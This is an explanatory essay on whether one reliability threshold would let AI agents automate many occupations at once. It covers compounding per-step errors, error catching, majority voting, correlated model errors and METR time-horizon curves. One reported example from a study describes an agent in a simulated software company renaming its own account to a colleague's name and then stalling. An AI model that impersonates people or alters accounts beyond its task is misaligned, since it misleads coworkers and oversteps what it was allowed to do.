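# Would one reliability threshold unlock the automation of many occupations?

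## What does the threshold claim say, and what would have to be true?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, choosing each based on the result of the last. Most current agents run on a large language model (a system that learns from vast amounts of text to generate new text), which developers connect to tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's order database. Suppose a shop asks an agent to handle a refund request. The agent looks up the order, reads the refund policy, decides whether the purchase qualifies, issues the payment and writes to the customer. Each of these actions is a step, and the whole refund is the task.

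An agent can get nearly every step right and still fail at the task, because one bad step, such as refunding the wrong order, may ruin everything after it. This is why people who work on agents describe success rates in "nines": 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Going from two nines to three raises the success rate by less than one percentage point, but it cuts errors from one in a hundred to one in a thousand.

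Reliability means how dependably a system does a task that it is able to do. An agent that reconciles a set of accounts on Monday but fails with the same files on Tuesday is capable of the task but unreliable at it. Capability has improved a lot. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, models now complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional a full day.

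How much reliability a system needs depends first on whether a person checks its work. In augmentation, a person reviews or directs what the system does, while in automation the system acts without anyone reviewing each result. *New Paper*, a 2026 article by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about their measurements of agent reliability, contrasts a coding assistant that sometimes suggests a bad variable name, which is annoying, with an agent that runs an industrial plant erratically, which is unacceptable. Tools like the coding assistant can be less reliable because somebody looks at the output. The argument over thresholds is about automation.

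Automating an occupation takes more than automating a task. Labour economists commonly treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, which can be very different from each other. An accountant prepares returns, but also chases clients for missing papers, judges which of two defensible treatments a client would prefer, and remembers what the tax office objected to last time. *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, lists what white-collar work involves besides well-defined tasks: coping with ambiguity, tracking unwritten institutional knowledge, coordinating with colleagues, and complying with rules. An agent that handles most of the bundle may reduce the number of accountants a firm employs, but it has not automated accountancy until it handles the rest or the firm reorganises the work so that the rest no longer matters.

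### A strong claim and a weak one

The threshold claim comes in two strengths, and people slide between them.

The strong form of the threshold claim is that most occupations require roughly the same level of reliability, and that once agents pass it, automation becomes possible in most of those occupations at about the same time. The weak form is that unreliability is the most common obstacle to automation, so raising reliability helps in many fields, though each may require a different level and reach it at a different time. If the strong form is right, the share of occupations open to automation would stay low for years and then rise sharply. If only the weak form is right, the share would rise unevenly, with some occupations opening long before others. Evidence that agents are unreliable, and that this costs their users money, supports the weak form but says little about whether the strong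 form is true.

One reason to expect a sudden jump is that when a task needs every step to go right, a small improvement per step can turn an agent that almost always fails into one that mostly succeeds. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, made a version of this argument in a March 2024 podcast with Patel, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*. He said that some abilities of language models seem to appear from nowhere because the test gives credit only when a whole string of outputs is correct, while the underlying success rate has been rising smoothly. This explains a jump on one task, but it takes further argument to show that many occupations would jump together.

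### The kinship with "AI-complete" problems

Computer scientists call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would also solve the other hard problems in AI. Fanya Montalvo proposed the term in the 1980s by analogy with the NP-complete problems of complexity theory, where a fast method for any one problem would yield a fast method for all the others. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, listed vision and natural language as examples in 1991, on the grounds that solving either would first require building a human-level intelligence.

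Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), turned the slang into a definition. It starts from an imaginary "Human Oracle", a function that can compute whatever any human mind can compute. A problem C is AI-complete if

- the Human Oracle can solve C, and
- some polynomial-time algorithm (roughly, one that stays practical as inputs grow) converts any other problem the oracle can solve into C.

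Yampolskiy argues that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, meets both conditions. A judge can pose any problem a human can solve as a question and treat the human's solution as the expected answer. Chess fails the second condition because a chessboard has too little room to encode arbitrary questions.

Replacing C with "make agents reliable" gives something close to the strong threshold claim. The fit is not exact, because Yampolskiy's definition depends on converting one problem into another. A machine that passes an unrestricted Turing test can deal with tax law because an interrogator can ask it about tax law, but reading X-rays reliably can't be converted into issuing refunds reliably. If the threshold claim instead means reliability at everything, it is nearly trivial, since an agent that dependably does every task in every occupation can obviously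 do the occupations. The strong claim is informative only if failures have an underlying cause that developers can fix without going through the occupations one at a time.

Past results on supposedly AI-complete problems also give some reason for caution. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants conversed for five minutes with a person and a machine simultaneously, then said which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was prompted to adopt a humanlike persona. This did not lead to the automation of most human work. The result doesn't refute Yampolskiy, because his argument requires an interrogator who may pose any problem a human can solve, and five minutes of chat is a far weaker test. But it shows that a practical test can be much less demanding than the ideal problem it is named after. Similarly,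 a system could score high on a reliability benchmark and still not work dependably in an office.

### Who has argued for it

The comparison with self-driving cars came early. In June 2022 alyssavance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, asked why driverless cars seemed stuck while language and image models raced ahead. The proposed answer was that benchmarks reward average performance and driving requires matching the human worst case. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles; at a guess of 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal mistake in ten billion decisions, or ten nines. The post describes each extra nine as typically "another unit of engineering effort", a slog that Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work, has called the "march of nines". (The estimate is rough, as the post admits. One commenter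 objected that drivers make far more decisions than that and can put most of the wrong ones right with the next.)

The plainest statement of a threshold comes from the same forum, in the comments on *Why I take short timelines seriously*, a January 2024 personal essay by NicholasKees on how soon human-level AI might arrive. A commenter suggested that language models might, like self-driving cars, prove very hard to get from 99% reliable to the 99.9999% that productive work demands. Somebody asked why that would matter, since the system would merely be skilled and unreliable. The answer was that reliability is part of skill, since nobody calls a car a good driver if it is excellent 99% of the time and crashes fatally the other 1%. An AI software engineer with inexplicable failures in 1% of its work would likewise be a strain to supervise. On this argument, people will not give AI control of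 many things, and AI will not be transformative, until it meets the kind of threshold that a self-driving car has to meet.

In March 2024, Sholto Douglas, then working on Google's Gemini models, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents had failed to take off because models lacked "nines of reliability", not because they could not process enough text at once. Douglas thought that agents might therefore arrive as "more of a step function", perhaps with the next increase in model size. Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors* quotes Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, as saying in early 2025 that a 1% error rate over a plan of 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest", until the chance of a correct answer is random.

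Douglas had second thoughts by May 2025, when Patel asked in a follow-up conversation, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, whether the missing nines of reliability were still what stopped software agents from doing a full day's work. Douglas, by then at Anthropic, said that in retrospect they were "probably not what's limiting them". He pointed instead to missing context, changes that span many files and problems without a clear boundary, and said agents did well wherever someone could give them a good feedback loop. In the same conversation, Bricken still thought the nines were the limit. The two work at the same company on the same models, so their disagreement suggests that it is harder than one might think to tell from agents' failures whether reliability is the bottleneck.

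The people cited above mostly say that agents won't get the job unless they are reliable. The strong claim is that reliability is also sufficient, and in most occupations at once, which none of them quite asserts. Even in 2024, Douglas wanted researchers to measure how often agents complete chains of work lasting minutes, hours or days, to learn how far each "job family or task family" could be automated. That would give a separate answer for each family.

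The domain-by-domain view is based on how developers improve models. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies building practice environments in which models learn to navigate a browser or make financial models in Excel. If models improve this way, they become reliable one skill at a time. Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether general methods will make agents better across the board or whether each dimension of reliability will take painstaking work of its own, which they call the "gazillion-dollar question."

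### Four premises

The strong claim is really a conjunction. It needs all of the following to be true:

1. Unreliability is what mainly holds automation back.
2. Failures in different fields have a common cause, so reliability rises in those fields together.
3. Occupations need similar levels of reliability.
4. Reaching the level is enough.

The weak form needs only the first premise and a weaker version of the second. Evidence can support or count against all four premises, provided that "reliability" means the same thing throughout.

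That proviso matters most for the idea that unreliability is the main obstacle. If every failure counts as unreliability, the premise is true by definition and useless. An agent that mishandles a client's affairs because nobody told it about the client's divorce has failed, but more nines of reliability would not have helped. The evidence so far is mixed. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites an Anthropic survey of 81,000 people in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI, but that does not show that unreliability is what keeps people in their jobs. The essay also mentions that redesigning work around a new technology is slow. In Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, an interview from April 2026, Hassabis named continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory as still unsolved. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as one of six barriers to human-level AI that a British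 government institute had identified. One could test the premise by finding out why organisations have decided not to hand over certain tasks, and by looking at tasks that people still do even though agents already do them dependably.

The best candidate for a common cause in the forum discussions is error correction. A participant in *Reliability is way more important than people realized*, an undated LessWrong exchange, argues that humans are not especially error-free but are much better than AI systems at noticing and fixing mistakes. If AI systems mainly lack this ability, and developers can supply it in a general form, then their performance should improve on both refunds and radiology. Douglas's remarks from 2025 are evidence against a common cause, because they attribute the faster progress in software to code either passing its tests or failing them, a check that essays lack. Redwood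 Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that, as of March 2026, public models with good supporting software could succeed half the time on certain easily checked programming tasks that would take a human between a month and several years. 80,000 Hours reports a full day for software engineering tasks. The two figures come from different methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but such a large spread within one profession is not what one would expect if a single quantity governed success everywhere. The direct test is to track the same models across many fields and see whether their failure rates fall together.

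It looks doubtful that different occupations require similar reliability, even on the proponents' own numbers. The commenter in *Why I take short timelines seriously* put the bar for productive work at six nines. Someone replied with a proposal to start where a 1% failure rate does no unacceptable damage, such as in locked warehouses, robot-only mines and shops after closing time, and guessed that improving and combining existing systems could automate 25 to 50 percent of the world economy this way. No calculation supports that percentage, but the reasoning is sound, because a robot cleaner that occasionally breaks a toilet is worth having if it still costs less than a human cleaner after repairs. The bar can still be high when no human is nearby. Another commenter imagined an assembly robot that wrecks itself and the machines around it 1% of the time, and so destroys more than it makes.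 Rabanser and colleagues put the requirement for unsupervised work in high-stakes settings at three to five nines, and doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. alyssavance estimates between seven and eight nines for each potentially fatal action in cosmetic surgery, and ten for each decision in driving. Some of these figures count whole tasks and others count single decisions, so a fair comparison would convert them to the same unit and add the error rates that employers, insurers and regulators actually accept.

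The premise that proponents discuss least is that reaching the threshold would be enough. Commenters on *Humans are very reliable agents* point out that the tools, procedures and second checks in existing jobs catch the errors humans tend to make, and that AI systems tend to make different ones. An AI system with the same error rate as the person it replaces could therefore do more harm, because its errors would get past safeguards designed for human ones. There are other obstacles too, such as managers declining to adopt a system that would pay for itself. To test the premise, we can look at fields where machines have already matched human reliability and see how much of the work they then took over and how long that took.

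## How does success per step turn into success on a whole task?

The threshold claim gets much of its appeal from a short calculation. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, an error on one step doesn't change the odds on the next, and any error makes the whole task fail. The agent will then complete a task of n steps with probability p^n. If p is 99%, it will complete a five-step refund about 95% of the time, but a 100-step job only about 37% of the time.

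| Per-step success rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because, when errors are rare, success depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors, n × (1 − p). A hundred steps at 99% and a thousand steps at 99.9% both give one expected error and a 37% chance of making none. Hassabis's example of a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps gives 50 expected errors and a chance of less than one in 10^21 of finishing the plan.

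Solving for n gives the longest task that an agent completes with some target probability q:

n = ln q / ln p

At even odds (q = 50%), an agent manages about 69 steps if it is right 99% of the time, 693 steps at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes feasible tasks about ten times longer. The target matters just as much. The agent that manages 693 steps at even odds manages only 105 if its employer wants 90% success, and 10 if the employer wants 99%. (How high q must be depends on what a failure costs.)

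What counts as a step is arbitrary. If we merge every ten steps into one, an agent that succeeds at 99.9% of steps becomes one that succeeds at about 99%, but it has a tenth as many steps to do, so its chance of finishing the task stays the same. A per-step success rate therefore means little unless we also know how many steps the task has.

### Why this looks like a threshold

An agent that succeeds at 97% of steps finishes about 5% of 100-step tasks, and one that succeeds at 99.95% finishes about 95%. The error rate per step falls roughly sixtyfold between those two points, a gain of a little under two nines of reliability. This is the kind of sudden jump that Bricken described.

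Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish. They cite a finding by METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, that the length of software task leading models complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. If the formula holds and steps take similar amounts of human time, each doubling corresponds to a halving of the per-step error rate. At that pace, leading models' success rate on a task of fixed length would take nearly three and a half years to rise from 5% to 95%.

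The climb also comes at a different time for each length of task. Ten-step tasks reach a 50% chance of success when the per-step success rate passes 93.3%, hundred-step tasks at 99.3% and thousand-step tasks at 99.93%. If the error rate per step halved every seven months, thousand-step tasks would reach that point almost four years after ten-step tasks. An occupation whose tasks mostly take ten steps would therefore become automatable well before one whose tasks take a thousand. Most occupations mix long and short tasks, so even a single occupation would become automatable gradually.

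The strong threshold claim could still hold if per-step errors fell several hundredfold within about a year in most fields, because tasks of every length from 10 to 1,000 steps would then reach the required success rate at nearly the same time. But whether errors fall that fast depends on how AI improves, and p^n gives no reason to expect it. The calculation also assumes the same p for every occupation, which is part of what needs to be shown.

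### What happens when only the length changes

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways, so Sinha and colleagues built a task where length is almost the only difficulty. They gave models a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning, and the prompt contains all the necessary knowledge.

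All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them in this test, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would put its per-step success at no more than about 95.5%, well below its nearly perfect first turn, so the rate must have got worse along the way. Part of the reason was that models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in view. The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before answering. (Whether agents on real tasks fail at a steady rate is a separate question.)

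Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a reasoning model could add in one turn while staying at least 80% accurate. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the formula, GPT-5's result implies about 99.99% accuracy per addition and Gemini's about 99.81%. That difference would barely show on a short quiz, even though GPT-5 could do a task eighteen times longer than Gemini could.

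The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. It is also unusually unforgiving because the model gets no outside signal when its total is wrong, whereas a bookkeeper who mistypes a figure will often find out when the accounts don't balance.

Those models are from 2025, but much newer ones also do worse as hard tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for simulated 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. With 13 stages to connect, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (the latter running inside the coding tool Claude Code) scored about a fifth of what they scored on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra held up much better when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex tool. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers in *The Horizon Gap* and concluded that this surrounding software,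 called the harness, often limits the length of task an agent can complete more than the model does. So p depends on the model, its harness and the kind of step, and it makes little sense to ask how many nines a model has on its own.

### Catching errors

The formula treats every slip as fatal, which is rarely true at work. Suppose that the agent, or something checking it, notices and undoes an error with probability d. The error rate that counts is then

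(1 − p)(1 − d)

If each step succeeds 99% of the time (p) and 90% of errors are caught (d), the effective error rate is 0.1%, and success on 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Raising p to 99.9% would have the same effect. A developer can therefore add a nine to per-step reliability by catching nine errors in ten, even if the agent makes errors just as often.

This only works if the error is reversible, the correction is right and the checking doesn't spoil good work. Errors that leave no trace also limit d. If a fifth of errors leave no trace, d can't exceed 80% even with perfect checking, and success on 100 steps can't exceed 82%.

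Agents often have trouble catching their own errors. Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck the running total on every turn. This helped Google's Gemma models early on, but the extra text soon filled their context windows. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

Outside information can help a model recover from errors it would otherwise carry forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small Qwen3 model process a ledger and keep count of the records. Partway through, Serval altered the model's last answer so that the count was too high by ten. The model carried the wrong count forward in all 20 runs. When Serval repeated the true count before every later message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. For this kind of error, d went from zero to one without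 any change to the model. However, the reminders came from a program that already had the correct count. A warehouse with a reliable stock database has something like that program, but a consultant working out what a client wants does not.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines less tidy settings. In one example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

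They then went through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those nobody acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response ever removed the error. The sample leaves out runs that agents rescued, so it can't be used to estimate d. An AI model also did the annotation. Still, the sample suggests that there is a lot of room to raise d, since the evidence was usually there. Restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs, though. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

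### Trying again and voting

Attempting each step more than once can also raise reliability. If correct results can be identified, as they can for code with a good set of tests, only one attempt has to succeed. If a step works 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, three attempts will all fail only 0.1% of the time.

When there is no way to check which answer is right, the usual substitute is a majority vote over several attempts. If there are two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability p, the majority of three independent attempts is right with probability 3p^2 − 2p^3. Voting on each step therefore raises 99% reliability per step to 99.97%, and the chance of getting 100 steps right to 97%. But voting favours whichever answer is more likely, so an agent that is right 40% of the time drops to 35%.

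The effect of majority voting therefore depends on whether it is applied to each step or to whole runs. An agent that is 99% reliable per step succeeds in 37% of its 100-step runs. If its failed runs all ended in the same wrong result, taking the majority result of three whole runs would lower its success rate to 30%, while taking the majority result of three attempts at each step would raise it to 97%.

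*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The system used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model even then, and made a fresh call for every move. Each call received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. The system kept sampling until one answer led every other by three votes, and it discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long.

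They derive the chance that such a vote picks the right answer when the winner needs a lead of k and there is a single wrong alternative:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At 99.9% accuracy per attempt, a run without voting would make about a thousand errors in a million steps. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the chance of a wrong decision falls to about one in a billion per step, and the whole run has roughly a 99.9% chance of having no errors. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical. But the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call, because long answers seldom match exactly.

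This is the best evidence that high reliability doesn't require a highly reliable model. But it is also a very favourable case, because the researchers supplied the strategy, the current position of the disks contains all the relevant information about earlier moves, and the steps are all alike. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether important real tasks can be divided this way.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles that take 143 moves. At a constant error rate, it should have solved about 72% of those that take 168 moves, but it solved 16%. It almost never erred on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and extra votes there only confirmed the mistake. Because its errors fell in the same places every time, o4-mini failed within 200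 moves with plain voting, although a weaker model had completed a million steps that way. Letting o4-mini look eight moves ahead when its votes disagreed raised its success rate to 76% on puzzles that take 195 moves.

Voting is also hard to apply to some work. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 calls that each depended on the last. If each call is 99% reliable, the formula predicts 14% success. On the provider where it worked, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct. Another 71 runs there never produced one. Counting all of those as failures lowers the success rate to 20%, which is probably too harsh because some were abandoned development runs. When separate copies of the model did the arithmetic and voted, most of the arithmetic errors disappeared.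 Nearly all the remaining failures came from the copy that carried the numbers from call to call, which voting couldn't correct because only one copy did that job.

### When copies make the same mistake

The usual way to account for shared errors is to treat N attempts as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In an example from *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6 independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) contains a theorem that, as the number of votes grows without limit, the share of wrong decisions settles at the share of cases in which a single attempt is more likely to be wrong than right. If an agent always fails on one particular step in every hundred and gets the rest right, it is right on 99% of steps, but no amount of voting will get it through a 100-step task.

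Nitarach reports slightly negative correlations between one model's repeated attempts at olympiad mathematics problems, which would make voting more effective, but the paper's formula can't measure the correlation. If v of N attempts at a problem are correct, the formula reduces to −1/(N − 1) for every v from 1 to N − 1, however strongly the errors are correlated.

Comparing the wrong answers is more informative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers per problem from two Qwen3 models, with and without reasoning. On 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers to the same problem from the larger model matched 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% of the time with it. The rate rose in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, which left fewer problems on which a vote could pick a wrong answer,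 and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that choosing the most common of 64 answers lowered accuracy on 57% of hard science questions for one small model and 66% for another, even though average accuracy rose slightly.

Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged text, and their votes together carried only about as much information as two independent votes.

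Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in a mid-2026 pool failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A scheme that picks one of the models' answers could therefore score at most 94.8% on those 330 problems. Faulty answer keys could account for some of the shared failures, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a few suspect items in a popular science test. But faulty keys wouldn't explain why models agree so often in so many fields.

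Better models may even share more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they agreed when both were wrong. If that continues, voting will help least with the last few nines of reliability, where the threshold claim depends on it most.

Extra attempts are also more useful in fields where answers are easy to check. On 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the vote often failed to pick it out. In programming, running tests could help identify the right answer.

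## Do agents fail at a steady rate as a task goes on?

The formula p^n assumes that an agent is as likely to fail on its hundredth step as on its first. That is, it assumes a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far. If the rate is constant, a single number predicts an agent's success on tasks of any length, and it makes sense to ask when that number will pass some threshold. The debate over whether the rate is constant in realistic work has mostly drawn on one dataset, which METR collected for another purpose.

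### How METR measures a time horizon

METR wanted a measure of AI progress that would outlast any one benchmark, so it measured tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on self-contained tasks. These professionals had about five years' experience on average. Picking the shell script out of four file names, one of the shortest tasks, takes three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, or an expert's estimate if there were too few. Agents then try each task several times (about eight in the original study, six now), and a program marks each run as a success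 or a failure.

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when task length is on a logarithmic scale:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted parameters. At t = h the success rate is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β), and in the original study it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

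Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for ten hours. The figure also applies only to tasks like METR's, because horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. METR's suite has few tasks left that are hard for agents, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

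METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because its data can't support one. METR (2026) estimated that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, but the whole suite has only 228. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be allowed to be broken or wrongly marked. If 2% were impossible, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

Even the 80% horizon isn't really a separate measurement, because the curve has only two parameters, so results on short tasks affect the fit for long ones, and vice versa. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) refitted the curve as if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its record was now strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The few failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower,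 and removing them steepened it.

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, so METR expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't establish how long the 99% horizon is today, which matters more for work that nobody checks.

### The half-life hypothesis

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

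success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is p^n with n counted in minutes of human working time instead of steps. Ord suggested the same mechanism, a chain of subtasks in which any failure ruins the whole task, and inferred that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. The hypothesis also explains why an agent that can do a day's work is less likely to finish two days' work, even if it takes the days one at a time. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day, it has a 25% chance of getting through both.

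The curve has one parameter and METR's has two, but Ord judged that they fit about equally well overall. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, the curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. It also predicts that the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, and each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take about two more years.

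Human results didn't fit a constant hazard rate. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that humans might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability, each with their own constant hazard rate. The second explanation also matters for agents.

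### Evidence that the rate falls

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for survival times when the risk changes as time passes. One way of writing it is

success rate = exp(−(λt)^k)

The scale parameter, λ, sets how quickly failures come. Halving it doubles the agent's horizon at every success rate. The shape parameter, k, sets how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is that of Ord's half-life model. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, as it does for infants, whose risk of dying drops after the early period. When k is 0.6, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter each time t doubles.

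Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had a lower λ, but k showed no relation to model size, so progress had come from lowering the hazard rate throughout a task, not from changing how it develops over the task. After METR added new data in February, λ for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 looked about the same as for humans, but k still differed. Hamilton read the low values of k as a sign that agents get better as a task goes on, and the even lower human value as a sign that people correct their errors better. Hamilton also warned that the two parameters are correlated and that the weaker models mostly failed at the start, which leaves little data for estimating their parameters.

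Within two weeks, Ord dropped the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord was persuaded because every model's k in the Weibull curve was significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. On the revised view, agents do better than the half-life predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. The threshold claim depends on the shorter tasks, where success rates are high. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant hazard rate implies a 99% horizon of nearly nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with k at 0.6 implies about half a minute.

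That doesn't settle the matter, because METR's logistic curve fits the data as well as the Weibull does. Hamilton found that each curve fit better for seven of 14 models, and when METR tested them on families of tasks left out of the fit, they predicted about equally well. Yet according to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before seeing the data, but thinks the bigger lesson may be that nobody knows the 99% horizon. The twentyfold gap is also sensitive to the details. If the two curves have the same 50% and 80% horizons, and the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, their 99% horizons differ only about twofold. Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart directly, from failures on very easy tasks, could take 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

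Choosing the right curve would not explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to AI models' results on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Both curves gave nearly the same ranking of the models, and the paper treats the logistic as a convenient summary, not an explanation of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

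### How mixing tasks lowers the rate

The hazard rate in these fits comes from comparing success on longer tasks with success on different, shorter ones. METR's results don't show when in a run the agent went wrong, so a k below 1 doesn't establish that an agent becomes less likely to go wrong as a run continues.

A hypothetical agent faces two kinds of task in equal numbers. It has a constant 50% chance of failing in each hour of a risky task and a constant 1% chance in each hour of a safe one.

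| Task length | Success on risky tasks | Success on safe tasks | Success on all tasks | Failure rate in the last hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 50% | 99% | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 98% | 61.5% | 17.4% |
| 3 hours | 12.5% | 97% | 54.8% | 11.0% |
| 4 hours | 6.3% | 96% | 51.2% | 6.6% |

The pooled failure rate drops from about 25% in the first hour to 17% in the second and keeps falling, even though the agent doesn't improve. Most of its risky runs fail early, so the surviving runs are increasingly the safe ones. The pooled rate falls for any mixture of different constant rates, whatever the numbers. Here, a Weibull curve through the one-hour and two-hour success rates has a k of 0.72, well inside the range that Hamilton found for leading models.

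Kwa and colleagues noted that METR tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) measured this using sets of repeated runs, each set by one agent on one task. If task length alone determined the chance of success, the runs would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of the sets. This happened in 83% of them, so an agent's chance of success depends heavily on which task it has, even after accounting for length.

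Imprecise human times add to the mixing of tasks of different lengths. METR estimated in its March note that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When tasks labelled as one hour really take anywhere from 20 minutes to three hours, the success curve flattens, which also lowers k.

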